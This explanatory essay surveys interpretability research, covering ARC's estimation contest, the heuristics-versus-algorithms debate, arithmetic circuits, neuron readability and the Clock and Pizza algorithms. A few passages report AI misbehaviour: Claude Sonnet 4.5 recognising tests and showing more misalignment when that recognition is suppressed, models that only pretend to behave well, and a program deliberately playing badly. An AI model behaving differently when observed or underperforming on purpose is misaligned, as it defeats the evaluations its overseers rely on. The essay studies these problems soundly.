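In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these algorithms. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The program's score is its squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it uses, with a minimum set for that share. Lower scores are better. Contestants can use any method, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

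AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of improved sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), describes the published entries, several of which replaced random inputs with 66,048 evenly spread directions and skipped neurons that were almost never active. The team Puffi also calculated the first nine layers mechanistically and used the result to correct its sampled averages, which reduced the error by 17.6%. A final rescoring removed two entries at the top whose accuracy no published technique could explain, but the entry that then took first place had no published explanation either.

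For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, to help methods like ARC's. In tests by jamesrahenry, the depth at which sampling overtook a simple mechanistic method rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. At the Phase 1 size, the two methods performed about equally well.

| Phase | Entry | Score (billionths) |
| --- | --- | --- |
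| 1 | Plain sampling | 647 |
| 1 | Puffi, mechanistic only | 1,653 |
| 1 | Puffi, evenly spread inputs with correction | 91 |
| 1 | First place, method unpublished | 18 |
| 2 | Plain sampling | about 1,200 |
| 2 | ARC's example using means and covariances | 393 |
| 2 | 504aldo, cumulants | 5.4 |
| 2 | First place on 10 September, method unpublished | about 2.7 |

The Phase 2 scores come from *Everything we tried* by 504aldo, whose entry ranked tenth on 10 September 2026. That entry propagates cumulants and beats plain sampling by a factor of about 200, so the conjecture looks much better on these networks than it did in Phase 1. But the entrants ranked above 504aldo had not revealed their methods, and 504aldo could only guess at them. The public ranking also wasn't final, because submissions stayed open until 17 October and a private test on new networks decides the prizes.

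### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks have learned nothing, so one objection is that they contain nothing to explain. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, and the inductive step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

That step is much harder because training can make one particular complicated pattern important, whereas in a wide random network it's enough to track the simplest departures from a normal distribution. Suppose a neuron learns to be active when an odd number of ten others are active, and those ten behave like independent coin flips. Any ten of the eleven neurons then look unrelated, and only a statistic involving all eleven reveals the connection. There are far too many such statistics to track, so the explanation would have to identify the one that matters.

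By the end of 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. An ARC researcher describes many of ARC's ideas about finding structure as "half-baked" and says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The researcher says continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

Cryptography gives another reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless even if a good explanation existed. This is why ARC plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

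A theorist who left ARC in January 2025 because of such doubts gives the full plan roughly no chance of success. The main worry is about facts that networks learn from data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and no analysis of its weights can derive those events. So an explanation has to include some regularities as brute facts. But if it can also include "this model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it is useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well.

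The opposite mistake is to explain too much. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better, but searching for it could use up the computing budget on physics that played no part in the model's behaviour.

At the time, ARC hoped that a well-designed scoring rule would determine how much effort to spend on each fact. It now thinks that when a task is purely computational, such as chess against a known program, the explanation should cover everything, including how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning. For real-world data, ARC would learn simple facts about the data from samples, such as "Obama" following "Barack", and deduce the model's behaviour from them. The claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method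 that selects simple facts wouldn't assume it.

ARC considers it safe to sample the data but not the model, because training has optimised the model, but not the data, to look good to people. This distinction makes it clearer what has to be explained, but nobody has shown that the approach works. The approach also requires ARC to first explain trained networks on purely computational tasks, which it can so far do only for tiny networks.

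### Prediction and understanding

Many people would say that a string of symbols no human can read isn't an explanation, however well it predicts. ARC partly agrees, describing its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

The discussion under *Returning to ARC* uses a chess program to show what such an explanation would provide. The explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out, but it wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess. If the program sometimes played badly on purpose, the predicted chance of winning would fall in those games, though the explanation wouldn't include a statement that the program wasn't trying.

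That is still more than one accuracy figure, because the matching sampling principle requires good answers to many different questions. But an estimator can predict well for reasons nobody knows. 504aldo roughly halved the error of the contest entry by assuming that part of the fourth cumulant is proportional to the covariance, with one fitted number for each layer. Why this works is an open question. ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on finely tuned constants (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, 2026), so it cares about how a prediction is produced as well as how accurate it is.

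A reader of Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition learns that the network adds angles, but not how often a particular trained network will be wrong. An ARC explanation would have to give that error rate, but it could do so without anyone learning that the network uses angles.

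## The view that many networks run on heuristics

A network can be right on nearly every input by combining many *heuristics*, partial rules that each give a useful hint on some inputs and no hint, or a wrong one, on others. No single rule in the network has to cover every input. Sceptics think training on varied data usually produces networks like this, and that the transformer that adds modulo 113 is unusual because its task has so much mathematical structure.

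This view is hardly controversial for some of what language models learn. No formula gives the capital of every country, so a model has to store the capitals more or less one at a time, and a complete description of the model has to list them. Researchers disagree about tasks that do have a short rule, such as addition or a board game. Sceptics think that even for these tasks a network may never learn the rule and may rely on partial rules instead.

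### Counting short descriptions

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives this scepticism a mathematical form. Choose a function f that grows more slowly than its argument, such as the square root. A program P has a *succinct* algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

Without a condition like this, the full list of a network's weights would count as an algorithm. Seiller's proposition is that the share of programs of size n that have a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows.

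This is because there are too few short descriptions for every long string to have one. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ strings of 500 bits or fewer. If each short string describes one long string, fewer than one long string in 2⁴⁹⁹ has a description half its length or less.

Seiller concludes that "generic parameter configurations" shouldn't be expected to have succinct algorithms, but leaves open whether trained networks do. A generic configuration is in effect a random one, and training doesn't choose weights at random. The same counting argument applies to computer programs. Nearly all possible programs are gibberish, but we can't infer anything from that about the programs people write.

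The count also assumes that each algorithm leads to only one program. Seiller mentions a fixed procedure for turning an algorithm into a program, but the definition doesn't require one. Without it, the proposition doesn't follow, because a short algorithm can have any number of long implementations. Nanda and colleagues' networks, for example, started from different random weights and ended with different ones, and the four steps of the angle algorithm don't determine the exact weights of any of them. So a network's weights can be hard to compress even when the computation is simple. The counting argument is a good reason not to assume that a trained network implements a short algorithm, but only experiments can show how often one does.

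### Othello

One of the first detailed cases for heuristics concerned Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the list of moves so far. A player who places a disc flips every unbroken line of enemy discs between it and another of the player's own. This one rule covers all 64 squares and all eight directions. In 2022, Li and colleagues found that they could read the state of the board from the network's activations. The network's input never included the board, so it seemed possible that it had learned the rules.

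In 2024, jylin04 and colleagues published an interim report on how the network computes the board, titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One neuron, for example, activates when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who moved. The same rule would work equally well one row down, but this neuron doesn't apply it there. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many such local rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a succinct algorithm.

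A network's rules form a bag of heuristics only if nothing much shorter than the full list of rules can generate them. Having many neurons with narrow functions is therefore not enough. The modular addition network has hundreds of neurons that each do a small and inaccurate part of the work, but one formula describes most of them, given a frequency and a phase for each. Similarly, if Othello-GPT had a copy of the A4 rule for every square and direction, one sentence could describe all the copies.

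### Arithmetic in language models

Addition is a fairer test of language models than recalling capitals, because addition has a short rule and the training data contain many examples of it. Three groups have examined the internal computations of models during addition, and their findings at first seem to disagree.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied four language models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the circuit, meaning the attention heads and perceptron layers that matter for the answer. They then examined individual neurons. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep most of the circuit's performance. Many of these neurons had a recognisable trigger. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of answers in that range, including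 the correct one, 158. Others respond to the range of one of the two numbers, to a remainder, or to a pattern of digits.

To test whether the model relies on these triggers, the researchers ablated the neurons whose heuristics matched a given prompt. Accuracy fell further than when they ablated the same number of other important neurons. They also looked at earlier versions of one model and found that heuristics already supplied most of its accuracy early in training, so nothing like grokking seems to have happened.

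Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They gave three models sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent each number n as a point on a helix. One coordinate grows in proportion to n, and the others are cosines and sines with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the real activations with values calculated from the helix, most of the activations' effect on the answer was preserved. They propose that the models combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b, much as the modular addition network adds angles, but they say they don't know exactly how the neurons do this.

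*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic researchers built a replacement for the model's perceptrons out of more readable features and traced how those features influenced one another. They found two parallel paths. One combines rough sizes and puts the answer near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to an answer ending in 5. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. The last-digit feature was also active in texts that required the same kind of addition without stating it, for example to work out a journal's publication year from its volume number. When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in schools.

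The parallel paths may be an artifact of the cross-layer transcoder that produced the replacement features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy network with a known mechanism, that these transcoders can represent a computation with several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations. The paper doesn't show that this happened with Claude's addition, but such an error could produce a trace of two short parallel paths.

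### How far the arithmetic findings conflict

Most of the evidence in the three studies is compatible. Suppose a neuron receives a wave with period 100 and outputs ReLU(cos(2π(s − 50)/100) − 0.8), where s is the sum. The cosine exceeds 0.8 only when s is within about 10 of 50 or 150, so someone who recorded when this neuron was active would call it a heuristic for sums from 40 to 60 and from 140 to 160. A neuron that receives a wave with period 10 and outputs ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9) is active only for sums that end in 5, and would look like a heuristic for last digits. Both neurons use the same kind of formula, so researchers could reasonably describe a network full of them as a bag of heuristics or as arithmetic on a helix. Anthropic's two paths could also fit, with the last digit coming from the waves of period 10 and the rough size from the slower parts of the helix.

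Researchers still disagree about whether one short formula covers most of the neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled many neurons' inputs with helices, which suggests that one formula might, but the fit was worse in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, an older model. They also can't yet state the formula for the central step. Nikankin and colleagues also studied multiplication and division, and adding angles doesn't multiply numbers. A model could easily add with something close to an algorithm and multiply with heuristics.

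All of these networks also make arithmetic mistakes. GPT-J gets roughly one in five of the two-digit sums wrong, so a program that always adds correctly would describe it poorly.

### The pragmatic turn and the reply to it

Even after work by three research groups, nobody yet has a complete account of how networks do simple sums. Some researchers, including Nanda's team, have stopped aiming for complete accounts. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains that the team now picks problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by *proxy tasks*, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

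Part of the reason was the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 working on. These networks rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features, but they always left an error that showed no sign of disappearing. The team had also predicted that classifiers built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly wrong. Ablation has a different problem, called *self-repair*, in which later parts of a model compensate for the removed part and make it seem less important than it is.

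Google DeepMind gives an example of partial understanding being useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it often recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to know what algorithm the model used to recognise tests, or whether it used one at all.

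Most of these reasons concern the tools and the size of the job, so they would hold even if every network contained a short algorithm. (Huang and colleagues' decompiler likewise failed on small transformers whose tasks had very simple rules.) The team says it can't rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and compares understanding a model to using a debugger. A programmer who prints only a few values at a time can hold a wrong theory for a long time, whereas a debugger exposes many mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also thinks an alignment method is more likely to keep working on new kinds of AI if people know why it works.

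Gao uses measurement to argue against the pragmatic view. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests of an explanation, so researchers have plenty of room to improve and can tell when they have. As an example of progress, Gao cites a 2022 circuit for working out which person a sentence refers to, which contained more than two dozen whole attention heads. OpenAI has since explained similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, although in models it had trained to be easier to interpret.

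A commenter under the essay objects that the world is very detailed, that AI systems absorb much of this detail, and that no person can keep all of it in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts doesn't fully solve the problem, because a person would still need to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Gao accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thinks a large effort to reach it is worth the risk.

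### Python programs in place of attention heads

If parts of a language model follow simple rules, it should be possible to remove those parts and run the rules instead. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried this with attention heads. They showed another language model examples of where a head attends in short stories, and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They then compared every head with all the programs and kept the best match for each. For over 95% of the heads in GPT-2, the best match was a program written for another head.

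They measured the effect in perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, which would take a model from 20 to about 23. Replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads with programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000%.

This is evidence for short rules inside language models, but it covers less than a reader might assume from the 25% figure. Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of those attend mainly to the first word. A head's attention has to add up to 1, so when no word is useful to a head, it often puts most of its attention on the first one. The researchers also ran tests in which they deleted heads instead of replacing them. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, deletion did as little damage as replacement until about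 a quarter of the heads were gone. On question-answering tests, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results in GPT-2 for about the first half of the heads. Where deletion works equally well, a program's success is very weak evidence that it describes anything the model uses. The programs did do better than deletion in later replacements, and in GPT-2 and Llama 3B they gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level of replacement.

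The programs also replace only part of a head. They determine which words the head reads from, while the model's weights still determine what it copies from those words and how the copied information affects later computation.

### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took a different approach and changed the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a computation over many others. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted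 text equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value selects the matching mark. Deleting these nodes ruins the model's performance on the task. This is a short algorithm in a network trained on varied data, though the researchers picked a task that looked simple.

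Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues realised that this must fail on long lists, because the same two brackets make up a smaller share of a longer text. When they tested it, the model did close long nested lists with only one bracket, as did ordinary transformers of similar ability. The circuit is short and readable, and its description predicted these errors. But it implements a heuristic, so finding a compact circuit doesn't show that a network has learned the general rule.

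*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the small circuits on tasks in ordinary English, but casts doubt on the method for finding them. It tests the method on a nonsense task, in which the sentence should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for choosing the right pronoun. Since training would not have taught the model the nonsense task, the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things. However, the replication set deleted nodes to zero, while OpenAI set them to averages, which the replication's author thinks may make the circuits more faithful, though larger.

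Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train a leading model this way, and they concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### What single neurons do

For years, researchers thought that most neurons in ordinary language models were unreadable, because a single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated. Several results from 2026 challenge this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and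 that another 7% or so have two related jobs.

Cammarata thinks that many apparently mixed neurons started with one job and expanded to related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. The 90% figure is a rough estimate from preliminary audits, and it depends on which activations are considered too weak to count and on what counts as one job.

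*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives firmer numbers for a different model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model could use a description to tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The comparison was with random text, which makes the test easier.

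In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, two otherwise unrelated answers that begin with "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

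### Readable parts and the length of the whole

These results make it more likely that people can work out what a given neuron does, but a description of the whole network would still be long. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million perceptron neurons. Using ten words for the positive side of each neuron and ten for the negative side would take more than 30 million words, and would still leave out how the neurons combine.

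The combinations are harder, because a connection's weight doesn't show whether the model uses it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a transformer passes all its information through a list of numbers that is too short to give every feature its own place. As a result, two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, and the connection then has no useful function. A reader who knew what every feature meant, but assumed the model used every connection, would infer many steps that never happen.

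Larger models seem to use more neurons for each prediction, which makes each prediction harder to explain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each word or word fragment to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so the larger model is sparser, but the number rose about twentyfold.

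The heuristics view also predicts readable neurons. Nikankin and colleagues could call arithmetic a bag of heuristics only because they could tell what many of the neurons respond to. Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron in a language model, the model could still be a very long list of partial rules. Showing otherwise would require finding a short formula that generates many of the neurons at once, as frequency and phase do in the modular addition network. The helix comes closest to this in a language model, but so far it covers only sums of two numbers below 100.

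## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

The transformers that add modulo 113 all seem to add angles, but networks with different starting weights use different frequencies. He and colleagues show that in perceptrons, the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two learning rules in networks that add modulo 31. Under both rules the networks rely on a small set of frequencies, but one rule spreads that reliance over more of them.

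Few people would call these different algorithms, because one formula covers all of the networks once you fill in the frequencies. The disagreement is about networks that seem to go through different steps. The *universality hypothesis* is the idea that similar networks learn similar solutions. If it's true, findings from small networks should carry over to large ones. If it's false, *A Toy Model of Universality* argues, researchers should concentrate on automated methods that can analyse each model of interest directly.

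### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Their standard one-layer transformers seemed to use angle addition, which Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock* algorithm. They also trained networks with the attention fixed to give every position equal weight. These networks learned the task too, but by a different procedure, called *Pizza*.

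Fixed attention can't multiply a wave in a by a wave in b, as the Clock requires. It can only average the two points on the circle. With w = 2πk/p as before, the average is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second factor depends only on the sum, so the averages for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into thin slices, which explains the name. To get from the half angle w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b), the network can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The two algorithms give these logits for a candidate answer c:

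- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the length of the average, which Yip and colleagues left out of their integral. For 0 + 29 at frequency 1, the point for 0 is (1, 0) and the point for 29 is (−0.999, 0.053), almost directly opposite. Their average, (0.001, 0.027), is nearly at the centre. The points for 14 and 15 have the same sum but lie close together, so their average stays near the edge.

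| Pair | Angle between the points | Length of the average | Clock logit for 29 | Pizza logit for 29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 and 15 | 6° | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0 and 29 | 177° | 0.027 | 1 | 0.027 |

For inputs 0 and 29, Pizza scores the right answer only slightly above the others, so a small error elsewhere can change the output. The network avoids this problem by using several frequencies. At frequency 2, for example, the points for 0 and 29 almost coincide, and their average has a length of 0.999.

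Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They removed all but one circle from the embedding of a fixed-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. With a single circle, the network was right on only 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b. When they did the same to a standard network, its accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

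They also measured how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two stored points. The Pizza uses only the average of the points, so moving either one by the same amount has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The similarity between the responses to the two points was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

### The switch between them

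Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with a mixture of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, one-layer networks of a given width switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Zhong and colleagues argue that this is because widening a network improves its linear layers more than its attention, since each attention weight is still a single number. Near the switch, some networks may run the Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

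The two algorithms don't account for every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for those with two to four layers. In others, the numbers lay along lines or looping three-dimensional curves. The cutoff for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may use distorted versions of the two algorithms, but Zhong and colleagues didn't analyse most of them.

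### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer modulo 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. From 0 to 14, the numbers with the first remainder are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and those with the second are 4, 9 and 14, so the answer is 14. Each list is a *coset*, which here means a set of numbers that share a remainder.

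A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues replace exact cosets with *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. Modulo 7, frequency 1 puts the numbers in their usual order, so the neighbours of 0 are 6 and 1. Frequency 2 puts them in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 0 are 3 and 4. If the answer is 0 or one of its neighbours on both circles, it must be 0. A ReLU neuron that receives a wave is active only on one stretch of a circle, so its activity is evidence that the answer lies in a particular approximate coset. The output layer adds up this evidence.

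This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues model the logits as a sum of m cosines with random frequencies. They prove that with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For a 90% chance of a lead worth a tenth of the right answer's score, six frequencies are enough when n is 113, and 13 are enough when n is a million. This agrees with the logarithmic growth they found in trained networks, which held for both prime and composite moduli.

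Replacing the first-layer neurons with ideal waves did not lower accuracy under most training settings, either in perceptrons or in both of Zhong and colleagues' types of transformer. Modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, all the architectures tended to learn frequencies that distinguish the cosets. For instance, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. This tendency supports the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because adding angles gives no reason to expect it.

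Perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding don't follow the logarithmic pattern. They learn all the available frequencies (29 for modulus 59). McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number of frequencies so sharply.

### The disc in both networks

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally at all. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. For one frequency in each, they plotted what the neurons receive for every pair of numbers. Both networks produced a filled disc, as Pizza predicts. If attention had already added the angles, all pairs with the same sum would have landed on the same point of a circle. The results were similar across hundreds of newly trained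 networks.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a different shape in perceptrons that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. The inputs to the neurons form a torus, the surface of a ring, because the network keeps the angles of a and b separate. Adding matching coordinates flattens the torus into the disc. The researchers therefore suggest that all of these networks learn either the torus or a flattened version of it.

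Some evidence still separates the Clock from Pizza. The theorem that rules out the Clock assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, which excludes products. That assumption fits most neurons, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in the standard transformers also receive a wave in a + b. The test based on moving the stored points distinguishes the two kinds of transformer fairly well, though not in every case. The disc also doesn't obviously explain why a standard network's accuracy was the same at every difference when it had only one circle left. The standard transformers may therefore be mostly Pizza with some Clock mixed in. If so, the original contrast and the claim that the Clock never occurs are both too strong.

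### Groups, cosets and representations

There has been a similar dispute over networks that combine permutations. A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a row of items. Given two permutations, the network must predict the single permutation that has the same effect as applying them in succession. The order matters, since swapping the first two items of ABC and then reversing the row gives CAB, but reversing the row first gives BCA.

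Permutations and modular addition both form *groups*. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element changes nothing when combined with any other, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and how you bracket a longer combination doesn't affect the result. In addition modulo 113, adding 0 changes nothing, and adding 113 − a undoes adding a.

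The six permutations of three items contain a smaller group, or *subgroup*, consisting of the two that leave the third item in place. Following both of these with the same further permutation gives a coset. There are three cosets, one for each place where the third item can end up:

| C ends up | Resulting rows |
| --- | --- |
| Third | ABC, BAC |
| Second | ACB, BCA |
| First | CAB, CBA |

If we know that A ends up first and C second, the row must be ACB. Cosets can therefore identify a permutation much as remainders identify a number.

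A *representation* assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. If A, B and C are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. Another representation is the *sign*, which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Both are *irreducible*, meaning they don't split into smaller representations that act separately. For modular addition, each frequency gives an irreducible representation, in which adding a number means rotating by an angle.

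### The dispute over permutation networks

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks for any finite group multiply matrices. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and multiplies the product by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer. It scores each candidate by the *trace* of the result, the sum of its diagonal entries. For the right answer, the result is the matrix that changes nothing, which has a trace of 2 in the triangle example. For a wrong answer, it's a reflection, with a trace of 0, or a rotation by a third of a turn, with a trace of −1. Angle addition is a special case, since the cosines in its logits are half the traces of rotation matrices.

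In a perceptron with one hidden layer, trained on the 120 permutations of five items, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits: the sign representation and the four-dimensional *standard* representation. Deleting the product of the standard matrices from the neurons raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than the roughly 4.8 that guessing would give. Perceptrons and transformers showed the same pattern for seven groups.

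However, the permutation networks differed across 50 random seeds in which representations they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks share a general algorithm but implement it in somewhat arbitrary ways, and against *strong universality*, in which they would learn the same features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The matrix product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons that used the standard representation, much less than either input's matrix did.

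In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network on permutations of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each input's contribution to a neuron takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

One neuron, for example, helps determine whether the item that starts in place 5 ends up in place 1. The permutation applied first moves this item to some place i. The other permutation brings the item from some place j to place 1. The answer is yes exactly when i = j, and the neuron tests this by adding two numbers:

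| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value if i is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value if j is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero only if the two places match. If i = 4 and j = 2, the sum is 4, so the neuron is active, and the item can't have reached place 1. If i = 2 and j = 4, the sum is −4 and ReLU sets it to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Neurons for the 25 combinations of starting and final places together rule out the wrong answers.

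Reconciling the two accounts took Stander and colleagues a lot of effort. They write that it's "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions", even for such a simple and well-understood task.

### Arrows that permutations shuffle

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier descriptions of the neurons were correct but incomplete. Three arrows from the centre of the triangle to its corners show why. Each rotation or reflection acts on the arrows as a matrix, but it only rearranges them, so each arrow has just three possible positions. Wu and colleagues call a set of arrows that the matrices rearrange in this way a *ρ-set*, after the usual symbol for a representation. A neuron that computes how far one of the arrows, once moved, points in a fixed direction *a* has only a few possible values, one for each coset. It therefore fits both Chughtai and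 colleagues' description and Stander and colleagues'. For permutations of five items, the standard representation has a ρ-set of five arrows in four dimensions.

Wu and colleagues' account also specifies how the neurons work together. For inputs x and y, the score of a candidate c is

−Σ (uᵀρ(c)v) · ReLU(uᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)v)

where the sum runs over all pairs of arrows u and v, and each pair has its own neuron or neurons. Because permutations only shuffle the arrows, the sum can be rewritten as

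−Σ (uᵀρ(x⁻¹cy⁻¹)v) · ReLU(aᵀ(u − v))

If c is the right answer, x⁻¹cy⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing. The pairs with u = v would then lower the score most, but their ReLU term is zero. This explains intuitively why the right answer scores highest, and Wu and colleagues prove that it does for some representations.

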